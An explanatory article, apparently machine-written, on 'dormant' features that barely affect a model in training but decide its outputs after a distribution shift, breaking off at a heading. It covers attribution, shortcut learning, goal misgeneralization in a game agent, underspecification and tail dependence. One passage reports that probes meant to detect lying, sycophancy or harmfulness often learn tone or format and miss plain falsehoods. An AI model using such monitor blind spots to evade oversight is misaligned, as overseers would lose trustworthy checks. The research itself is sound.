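# Detecting features that matter little in training but decide a model's behaviour after a distribution shift

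## How can a feature be minor in training and decisive later?

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. The model learns to represent properties of its inputs, such as whether a photograph contains fur, a sentence is in the past tense, or a borrower has missed a payment. A *feature* is a property that a model represents internally and can use to compute its output. Most important features are easy to notice because they change the outputs on ordinary data. A *dormant feature* has little measured effect on the model's outputs on its training data, but would decide the outputs if the data changed in a particular way.

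Dormant features are a practical worry because developers test a model before release mostly on data like its training data, where these features have little effect. The study of such features draws on several fields. Research on shortcut learning examines models that rely on cues that predict the right answer in training but fail elsewhere. Statisticians have a theory of tail dependence, in which variables that usually seem weakly related become extreme together. Interpretability research provides methods for scoring what a model relies on and for reading its internal states.

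### What can change about the data

A model's *training distribution* is the set of probabilities with which inputs and their labels (the correct answers) occur in its training data. Data drawn from it are *in-distribution*. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data the model receives in use. Data from the changed distribution are *out-of-distribution*.

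The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts distribution shifts into three classes. Covariate shift changes how often inputs occur. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Label shift changes how often each label occurs but not the inputs typical of each label, as when a disease becomes common but its symptoms stay the same. Concept shift changes the relation between input and label. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) cites consumers' buying behaviour before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic as an example.

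In this scheme, covariate shift covers two different events. A value may become more common, or two features that always occurred together may start to occur separately while each stays as common as before. The second event and concept shift are both kinds of *regime change*, a distribution shift in which the relations between variables change, not only how often their values occur.

A *core feature* keeps its relation to the label across the shifts that matter. A *spurious feature*, or shortcut, predicts the label in training but not under those shifts. Either can be dormant, so a dormant feature is not always a defect. For example, a warning sign that appears twice in a medical model's training data is dormant, but the model would weigh it correctly the third time.

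### Scoring what a model relies on

An *attribution* is a score for how much an input or internal feature contributed to an output. Researchers compute such scores in three main ways.

A gradient score measures how fast the output changes when the feature's value changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. It takes little compute, but it is near zero wherever the output is locally flat, even if a larger change in the feature would change the prediction a great deal.

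A Shapley score, a measure from cooperative game theory, is the change in the model's output when a feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. The scores for one prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and a reference output, such as the model's average output.

An *ablation* score comes from removing or neutralising part of the model and measuring what changes. The experimenter sets the part to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to its value on another input.

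All of these methods need a reference point, and the choice of that point can determine the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with a model that multiplies two inputs, explained at the point where both equal 1. A method that adds up gradients along the straight line from the reference to that point gives each input half the credit if the reference is (0, 0), but gives the second input all the credit if the reference is (1, 0). Both results are correct, but they explain the change in output from different starting points.

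Each of these scores can describe a single prediction. To call a feature important to the model as a whole, analysts usually average, and *φ-Table* (2025) gives the common formula:

I_j = (1/m) Σ_i |φ_ij|

Here φ_ij is the Shapley score of feature j on the i-th of m inputs. The overall importance score depends on which inputs are chosen. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) makes this dependence explicit by defining the global score as an average over the data distribution. Such a score measures a model and a distribution together, so the same model gets different scores on different data.

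A Shapley score can depend on the dataset even before any averaging. For a linear model, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives one common form of the score as β(x − μ), the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean in the dataset. A feature with coefficient 2 and value 3 scores 4 if the mean is 1, and 0 if the mean is 3. This is the *interventional* score, which fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. The *observational* score fills them in with values that tend to accompany the known ones. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality without giving it body mass index, yet body mass index still had a nonzero observational score because it correlates with measurements the model did use.

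The usefulness of parts of a network also depends on the data. In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer network to infer a straight line from example points, with slopes and intercepts between −1 and 1. They then searched for layers whose removal would improve accuracy. They found none for lines from the training range, but for lines with coefficients between −2 and 2, pruning reduced the mean squared error from 0.0405 to 0.0344. The pruned network did far worse than the full one on the training range, with an error of 0.0118 against 0.000008. The pattern recurred in a model with 120 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on mathematics. Every layer was worth keeping for mathematics problems, but removing some layers raised accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU from 47 to 54 per cent.

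### Reading what a model represents

Attribution starts from a model's output, while probes and sparse autoencoders start from its *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called an *SAE latent* and has its own activation on a given input.

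Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can both find a feature that the model never uses. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. For SAE latents, *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) separates four claims that are easy to confuse: that a feature tracks a concept, that intervening on it changes behaviour, that its natural values are enough to produce the behaviour, and that the model's own computation depends on it. Che and Li tested a published latent that responds to names unfamiliar to a language model. Setting it to extreme values made the model decline to answer, but the values it takes on ordinary inputs had almost no effect. An explanation that called this latent the cause of declining would not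 be *faithful*, meaning that it would not reflect the model's actual computation.

### Four kinds of dormant feature

Suppose a classifier answers yes when a single number, the *logit*, is positive and no when it is negative. A logit with only two or three terms can contain a dormant feature. In the examples below, a feature written as ±1 takes each value half the time, and features are independent unless otherwise stated.

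A feature can be dormant because it is **rare**. Let

logit = a + 10b

where a = ±1, and b equals 1 in one input out of 10,000 and 0 otherwise. Taking a contribution to be coefficient times value, the mean absolute contribution of a is 1 and that of b is 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001, so a looks a thousand times as important. Now let b equal 1 in half of all inputs. Its mean contribution is 5, and whenever it is present the logit is 9 or 11 and the answer is yes, whatever a may be. No parameter has changed. Sampling makes matters worse: in 1,000 inputs drawn from the training distribution there is a 90 per cent chance that b never appears, and its measured contribution is then exactly zero.

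Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, encountered this problem in a mortality study of 14,407 people with 79 measurements each. They point out that an average importance score combines the size of an effect with its prevalence. When they plotted every person's score separately, many medical tests showed long tails, meaning that they ranked low overall but were extremely important for a few individuals. Plotting individual scores works well if the sample includes at least a few of the rare cases, but it cannot reveal the importance of a feature that never varies in the sample. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, similarly define a "dormant direction", a narrower term than "dormant feature", as a direction in the activations that could steer the output but does not differ between the inputs being compared.

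A **redundant** feature may be present in every input. Let

logit = 2a + 3b

with a = b = ±1 throughout training, so that the logit is always 5 or −5. Remove b and it becomes ±2; remove a instead and it becomes ±3. The sign survives either way, so an ablation study that counts changed decisions finds both features dispensable. Should a and b ever disagree, b wins: with a = 1 and b = −1 the logit is −1. If the label follows a, the model now errs on every such input, and nothing in its training accuracy could have hinted at it, since the data never said which of the two was the core feature.

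In this example, observational Shapley scores give a and b 2.5 each, as they would for any two weights that sum to 5, so they can't show which feature has the larger weight. Interventional scores are 2 and 3, in the right order, because they are computed by running the model on mismatched pairs that never occur in the training data. These unrealistic inputs reveal the difference between the weights here, although using them is a standard criticism of interventional scores.

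Language models have redundancy of this kind, and they can also compensate when parts are removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when experimenters remove one set of attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words), other heads become more important. Che and Li conclude that when several components carry the same information, removing one leaves the behaviour intact, so an ablation that has no effect does not show that the component was unused.

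A **suppressed** feature has a large effect that something else cancels. Let

logit = r + 5h − 5s

with r and h equal to ±1, and s = h on familiar inputs. The last two terms cancel and the logit is just r. If s falls to 0 on unfamiliar inputs, the logit becomes r + 5h, which is ±4 or ±6 and always has the sign of h. The feature that had no net effect now makes every decision. Whether ablation exposes h beforehand depends on the wiring. If h and s are separate inputs, deleting h alone leaves r − 5s and changes half of the decisions, which nobody could miss. If the network computes s from h, deleting h removes both, the logit stays at r, and h looks irrelevant.

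It is less clear how common this is in real networks. Makelov and colleagues describe components that contain two subspaces whose effects cancel, so that the component appears dormant, but they doubt that such exact pairs are widespread. Partial opposition is better documented. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually weakened and then reversed the signal in these core neurons while measuring what other parts of the network contributed. One neuron in Google's Gemma model went from opposing the verdict by 2.1 units to supporting it by 3.9. Of 81 such downstream parts, 68 responded to the core, 52 of them by opposing it. That proportion probably does not generalise, because the researchers had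 picked parts whose weights connect to words for truth and falsity. More usefully, they found that the response was close to linear within the range of natural activations, which suggests that the opposition was already present and that ablation releases it. A full parallel to h would be a mechanism that a model suppresses only on familiar data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) proposes one as a hypothesis, for small networks that fall back on a crude rule when inputs are unfamiliar.

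An **unread** feature has no route to the output at all. Let

logit = a + 0·u

where the activations encode u = ±1 perfectly. A probe recovers u every time, while gradient and ablation scores are zero on every possible input. Retraining that raises the weight from 0 to 3 turns the logit into a + 3u, and u then wins every disagreement with a.

Experiments confirm that networks hold this kind of information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) sorted SAE latents by whether a probe relied on them and whether the model's own output was sensitive to them. Intervening on the latents that only the probe used changed the probe's predictions but not the model's behaviour. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives an idealised calculation of how a feature that the output ignores might start to affect it. It treats fine-tuning, which is further training on new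 data, as a change to the final layer of weights while the encoding stays fixed. The first adjustment to those weights is proportional to how far the new data have changed the right answers for each encoded feature. So if the new data make u informative, training only has to connect the output to a feature that the network already encodes.

Rare, redundant and suppressed features therefore need only new inputs to become decisive. Even with frozen parameters, the model's behaviour changes as soon as the shift begins. An unread feature cannot affect behaviour on any input until the model's parameters change. This distinction is less clear for systems that developers retrain on incoming data, because a shift then changes both the inputs and the parameters.

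The table shows how the four dormant features score on their own training distributions. The Shapley columns give mean absolute values, ablation replaces a feature with its mean, and the row for h treats s as a separate input.

| Dormant feature | Gradient | Interventional Shapley | Observational Shapley | Decisions that ablation changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare (b) | 10 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 in 20,000 |
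| Redundant (b) | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | none |
| Suppressed (h) | 5 | 5 | 0 | half |
| Unread (u) | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The rare feature scores 0.002 here rather than 0.001 because Shapley scores are measured from the mean. Only the unread feature scores zero on every measure, so whether a feature appears to have little weight depends partly on the measure. The gradient column looks better than it should because a linear model has the same gradient at every input, whereas a deep network can be flat in the region its training data cover and steep outside it.

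### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Someone who worries about dormant features may want any of three things, and success at one is often mistaken for success at another.

*Frequency estimation* asks how often a rare behaviour will occur. Plain sampling is inefficient because a behaviour with probability p appears only Np times on average in N samples. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a rare event into nested, milder ones and multiply the conditional probabilities. For example, four steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results, which makes it possible to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Forecasting Rare Language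 Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small evaluations to large deployments. Its forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases.

Each of these figures applies only to a particular model and a stated source of inputs. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures are reference measures, not estimates of how often a behaviour will occur in deployment. In the rare example, even a perfect estimate that b occurs once in 10,000 inputs gives no information about a distribution in which it occurs in half of them.

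*Shift detection* tests whether the data have already changed in a way that matters to the model. Mougan and colleagues compute Shapley scores on held-out data from the training distribution and on new data, then train a second classifier to tell the two sets of scores apart. If it does no better than chance, they conclude that the model is using its inputs as before. In one test, they gave two independent variables a correlation of 0.2 without changing either variable's distribution. With 50,000 samples from each source, standard tests on each variable separately detected no change, but the Shapley scores of a model that had learned the variables' product clearly differed.

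The method does not need labels, but for that reason it cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the right answers change but the distribution of inputs does not. With labels, an analyst can attribute a model's errors, instead of its predictions, to its input features, as Lundberg and colleagues did for a hospital model. When they deliberately swapped the codes of two operating rooms, the overall error did not reveal the problem, but the score for one of the rooms jumped immediately. Both methods can detect a shift only after the new data arrive, and by then the dormant feature may already be determining the model's predictions.

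*Advance detection* is the hardest of the three. It requires identifying the feature, and preferably the shift that would make it decisive, from the model and the data available beforehand. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that an explanation checked only on the distribution that produced it can give an illusion of understanding. They would treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it under controlled shifts that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the competing shortcuts. For the redundant model, that means building inputs in which a and b disagree. This is easy for a developer who knows that b is there, but one who has only seen a and b together may have no reason to think of them as two features.

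## Why do models hold features that their training does not require?

When two features predict the label equally well, many ways of dividing the weight between them fit the training data, and training may produce any of them. Training may also leave the model with features it does not need. Much of the early evidence for this comes from image classifiers and game-playing agents from around 2020.

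### Shortcuts in image classifiers and game-playing agents

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups many known cases of reliance on spurious features under the name *shortcut learning*. Its smallest example is a three-layer network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so a classifier could use shape, location, or the number of white pixels. Any of the three would also work on new images from the same source. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer predicted the answer.

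The same thing happened with real photographs, where classifiers recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. A pneumonia detector worked well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but poorly on those from others. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess the diagnosis fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

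*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a benchmark that is a controlled version of the cow problem. Each image shows a bird pasted onto a background of land or water, and the model must classify the bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images, and the rarest of the four combinations of bird and background has only 56 images. A model that used only the background would be right on 95 per cent of the training images, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the combination it handles worst.

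*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated a similar failure in agents that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect coins placed anywhere.

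The coin had very little influence on the original kind of agent. The follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023) compared such an agent with a scripted player that only moved and jumped to the right. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and the scripted player in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

Langosco and colleagues ran a further experiment to test whether the agent was instead heading for the wall at the end of the level, which in training was always next to the coin. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Yet the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same data.

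In another of their experiments, it is debatable whether the agent took a shortcut. They trained it to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether colour is the spurious feature or the core feature depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to find yellow things or lines, and the training data fit both goals.

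### Many models fit equally well

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on other data.

Their simplest case is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model, an infected person passes on the disease at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. The values β = 0.4 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, as do β = 0.8 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 40 per cent of the population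 infected at once, and the second with about 8 per cent.

Training can leave many of a neural network's parameters undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 50 times. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other arbitrary choices. The 50 copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was almost no use for predicting its accuracy on pixelated ones.

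Their genetic example involves redundant features. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model that predicts a trait from DNA can use just one variant from each cluster. The researchers built 1,000 models of eye pressure that differed in which variants they used. All did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Their accuracy varied much more on the database's "non-British" participants, and the rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

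Reliance on a particular shortcut can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them agreed closely with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). They then measured how strongly each copy associated occupations with men or women. Across the copies, the correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

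Some shortcuts have a cause other than underspecification. Doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier trained on the photographs came to rely on the ink. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the image, so even the best possible model for those data would use them. Under underspecification, a model that relies on the core feature might fit the data just as well, but the training procedure has no way to select it.

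### Which feature gets the weight

Training consistently favours some kinds of feature, so the random seed does not fully determine which features a model learns. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes artificial datasets in which one simple feature and several complex ones all predicted the label. It counts a feature as simpler if a decision boundary using that feature alone needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. Randomising the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomising all the complex features left it perfect. Increasing the number of complex features did not change this.

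In those datasets the simple feature was as good a predictor as the others. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network would rely on a worse predictor if it was easier to extract. They distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. In one experiment the core feature indicated the right label 90 per cent of the time and the shortcut 85 per cent, but the shortcut's signal in the input was 64 times as large. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically optimal classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and nearly absent in linear models.

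The size of a feature in an image has a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network on pictures containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the class. The network tended to rely on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour was a more reliable guide to the class. Classifiers may rely on backgrounds partly because backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

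Training settings also affect which features a model relies on. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Across a range of datasets and architectures, higher learning rates made networks rely less on the spurious feature and more on the core one. An analyst therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model as well as what data they used.

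### Networks that follow the background still encode the bird

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used the Waterbirds dataset to test whether a network that classifies birds by their background also represents the bird itself. They trained ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on three versions of the data, in which the background matched the bird in 50, 95 or 100 per cent of images. They then tested each network on the same kinds of birds against land, water and plain grey backgrounds.

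| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, land and water backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row was trained without any mismatched images, and on its worst group it was less accurate than chance. When the background was removed, it was nearly as accurate as a network trained only on images with grey backgrounds, which scored 95.5 per cent. It had encoded the bird, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

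If the problem lies in the output layer's weights, refitting them should fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues froze every layer except the output layer, which they refitted by logistic regression on a small held-out set where all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Worst-group accuracy on the standard benchmark rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent.

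To assemble the balanced set, someone must already know that backgrounds are the problem and have images in which the background doesn't match the object. The set must also resemble the data that come later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that last-layer retraining lost substantial accuracy on coloured handwritten digits when the make-up of the minority groups changed.

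The core feature cannot always be recovered from a trained network. Kirichenko and colleagues also used "Dominoes" images, which have a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture, the core feature, below it. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks had zero accuracy on the worst group. A classifier trained on their final activations could still identify the bottom picture accurately if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or a truck.

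### When training keeps a feature and when it loses one

A network trained on Waterbirds seems to encode the bird mainly because its earlier training on ImageNet, a broader task, required it to. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) refitted the output layer of an ImageNet network before and after training it on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds training improved the worst-group result by only 1.81 points.

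Training on a single task can also produce both features, because using both may reduce the error. Ye and colleagues analyse a linear model in which the label equals a core signal plus noise of variance c, and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance s. The predictor with the lowest training error gives the core feature a weight of

α = s / (c + s)

and gives the spurious feature the remaining 1 − α. If c = 1 and s = 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the mean squared error is 0.8. Using the core feature alone would give an error of 1. Both features are noisy guides to the same label, so a combination of them predicts it better than either one does.

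The same formula explains when last-layer retraining fails. If c = 4 and s = 1, the core feature gets a weight of only 0.2. After the shift, the refitted output layer has to amplify this weak signal. Because the network's internal features mix the core and spurious features, this also amplifies the spurious feature, which is now pure noise. Ye and colleagues prove that retraining gets close to the best achievable error when the core noise is much smaller than the spurious noise, but can end up far above it when the core noise is much larger.

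Their experiments agree with the theory. They added core noise to Waterbirds by flipping some of the labels, while keeping mismatched backgrounds at 5 per cent. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, training on Waterbirds no longer helped, and the refitted network did 5.5 points worse on its worst group than the ImageNet network that had never seen the data. On Dominoes images, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on which feature was noisier. Their remedy is to identify the main directions of variation in the original network's activations without using labels, freeze these, and train the rest. With 10 per cent label noise, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.6 to 92.4 per cent.

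In the opposite case, a network has learned the core feature well and no longer needs the spurious one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied this with small networks and inputs made of +1s and −1s. In one set-up, the core feature was the product of ten entries and always equalled the label. The spurious feature was the product of four other entries and equalled the label 90 per cent of the time. Products of fewer entries are easier to learn, so the networks learned the spurious feature first.

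Learning the spurious feature slowed the learning of the core feature. If the spurious feature agrees with the label with probability λ, then once the network has learned it, the training signal for the core feature is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.36 at λ = 0.9 and about 0.04 at λ = 0.99. The networks eventually learned the core feature, but by then their neurons had split into two groups, one for each feature. The spurious group persisted with stable connections to the output, and penalties on large weights did not remove it. The spurious feature faded as the core feature took over only when λ was low, at around 0.6.

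Their simplified version of the final state shows why. Let the output be

logit = C·f_c + S·f_s

where f_c and f_s are the core and spurious features, each ±1. With λ = 0.9, the value of S that minimises the training loss is log 9, or about 2.2, before the network has learned the core feature (C = 0). If C has grown to 5, the best S is still about 1.1. The logit is then ±6.1 or ±3.9 and always has the sign of the core feature, so the spurious feature is dormant. But if something in the new data weakened the core signal to less than 1.1, as fog might do to the outline of a bird, the spurious feature would decide every answer.

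Qiu and colleagues find that last-layer retraining works largely by cutting the output weights of the neurons that encode the spurious feature. Their artificial data keep the two features in separate entries, which makes neurons more likely to split cleanly between the features than in real data. Their evidence from images is less direct. When they refitted the output layer to predict each feature in turn, the two versions relied on largely different neurons.

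### Predicting which feature will win

A 2026 study of language models tried to predict the outcome of such competitions. The researchers defined 37 features of a text, each with two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and true or false. They then trained classifiers on data in which two features always went together. For example, one class contained only Spanish code and the other only English prose. To see which feature the classifier had learned, they tested it on English code and Spanish prose, and found that it had learned the language.

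The researchers could make valid tests from 663 of the 666 possible pairs of features. They ran each pair in both directions (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), which gave 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and a second model checked that each had the intended features. The researchers built classifiers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, both by fine-tuning the whole model and by training linear probes on its activations.

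The researchers propose that each feature has a single number, its *strength*, and that the difference between two strengths predicts how much the classifier will favour one feature over the other, as chess ratings do for players. They measure this preference as the classifier's average log-odds on the mismatched passages. To test the idea, they left out one pair of features at a time, estimated the strengths from the other pairs, and predicted the result for the missing pair. They correctly predicted which feature the classifier would favour in 92.4 per cent of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5 per cent for probes. Passage length and topic predicted this about as well as chance.

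For probes there is a simple explanation. Let v_A be the average change in the activations when feature A is switched on, and v_B the same for B. A probe trained to separate passages with both features from passages with neither points roughly along v_A + v_B. A passage with A but not B lies at (v_A − v_B)/2 from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

½(v_A − v_B)·(v_A + v_B) = ½(|v_A|² − |v_B|²)

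The cross terms cancel, leaving one number for each feature. The probe relies on whichever feature shifts the activations more. The size of that shift is a form of availability that researchers can measure before they train the probe.

The weakest features included lying, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim), harmfulness, and a model's references to itself as an AI. Leetspeak (writing "4" for "a", and so on) and language were among the strongest. A developer who trains a lie detector on lies that share a tone or format is therefore likely to get a detector of tone or format. Making the lies more blatant did not reliably help. In one test, the classifier learned from passages where lies came with emotional language, then received an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false. It put the passage in the unemotional, truthful class at odds of about 270 to 1. In a 27-billion-parameter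 model, harmfulness became more competitive under fine-tuning, but lying, sycophancy and self-reference gained less.

An automated AI system carried out most of the study to human designs, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and they put the chance that the overall story is right at around 80 per cent. They worry most about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. The general pattern deserves more confidence than any single comparison because the ranking of features carried over to four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

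If the pattern holds, we can predict which redundant feature a model will rely on much better than underspecification alone would suggest, at least when one feature is clearly stronger. The result still depends on chance when two features have similar strengths. In those cases, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on, and about 40 per cent of fine-tuning runs ended with a classifier that gave the same answer to nearly every input.

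A single number per feature also cannot capture every result. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident, happy passages formed one class and hedged, sad ones the other, but it learned confidence when the researchers paired confidence with sadness. A fixed strength for each feature would predict that it learned the same feature both times. The scheme also partly failed when six features competed at once.

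The accuracy figures apply to new pairs of features that the researchers had already measured, since each feature in a left-out pair had appeared in about 35 other pairs. For an unmeasured feature, the best available guide to its strength under fine-tuning is how far it moves the original model's activations. The two had a rank correlation of 0.85 when the activations were measured just before the model answered. But this measurement requires passages with and without the feature, so an analyst must first suspect that the feature matters.

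An analyst who suspects a shortcut can add training data on which it gives the wrong answer. The researchers added one of the two missing combinations, such as English code, and labelled it by the weaker feature, which they wanted the classifier to learn. The classifier then handled the remaining combination correctly in 69 per cent of cases. This usually failed when the two features differed in strength by more than about 12.7 units of log-odds, and most of the failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviours.

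## How can two variables look weakly related and still be extreme together?

A redundant feature stays dormant while it agrees with the feature it duplicates, and a suppressed feature does so while its counterpart cancels it. An analyst might begin to judge how dependable such a relation is by computing the *correlation*, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the points on a scatter plot follow a straight line. But correlation averages over all the data, so it mostly reflects ordinary cases, and two variables with a low correlation can still reach extreme values together.

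### What correlation leaves out

Pfeifer (2013), in *Correlation, Tail Dependence and Diversification*, gives an example with two insurance losses, X and Y, which have these joint probabilities:

| | X = 0 | X = 50 | X = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 0 | β | 0.440 − β | 0 |
| Y = 40 | 0.554 − β | β | 0.001 |
| Y = 50 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The number β can be anything from 0 to 0.440. Changing it moves probability among the four ordinary cells at the top left, without changing how often each loss occurs. The correlation runs from −0.95 at one end of the range to 0.79 at the other, and is zero when β is about 0.24. Changing β does not affect the large losses. When X takes its largest value, Y does too 80 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent if the two were independent.

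The four ordinary cells hold 99.4 per cent of the probability, so a sample of 100 has a 55 per cent chance of containing only ordinary cases. An analyst who had seen only such a sample might mistake the first joint loss for a regime change, even though the relation between X and Y was the same as before.

Correlation works well for some distributions. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, call it a natural measure of dependence for elliptical distributions, which include the normal. They trace several common mistakes about risk to the assumption that what holds for elliptical distributions holds for all distributions.

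### Sklar's theorem

A variable's *distribution function* F(x) is the probability that the variable is at most x. Applying F to each of the variable's values turns it into a rank between 0 and 1, so a value with rank 0.9 is higher than 90 per cent of the others. The ranks of any continuous variable are spread evenly over this range, whether the variable is a temperature or a loss in dollars.

A *copula* is the joint distribution function of two such ranks: C(u, v) is the probability that the first is at most u and the second at most v. Sklar's theorem, which the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959, connects it to the original variables. If X and Y have distribution functions F and G, and H(x, y) is the probability that X is at most x and Y is at most y, then

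H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y))

Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) explain in *The Devil is in the Tails* that the theorem works in both directions. Every joint distribution has a copula, which is unique if the variables are continuous, and any copula combined with any two individual distributions gives a valid joint distribution. We can therefore describe how each variable behaves alone, using F and G, separately from how the two depend on each other, using C.

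The simplest copula is C(u, v) = uv, for independent variables. If the two ranks are always equal, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v. For any copula, the probability that both ranks exceed q is

1 − 2q + C(q, q)

At q = 0.9, this gives 1 per cent for independent variables and 10 per cent for variables with equal ranks.

Taking logarithms, or any other transformation that preserves order, leaves the ranks and therefore the copula unchanged, but it can change the correlation a great deal. Pfeifer constructed a copula in which X and Y have the same rank in the lowest 99.4 per cent of cases, while in the top 0.6 per cent the order is reversed, so that the highest X goes with the lowest Y in that group. He applied it to pairs of lognormal losses, whose logarithms are normally distributed. The correlation was 0.998 when the logarithms had a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.06 when they had a standard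 deviation of 3, although the copula was the same.

### Three copulas

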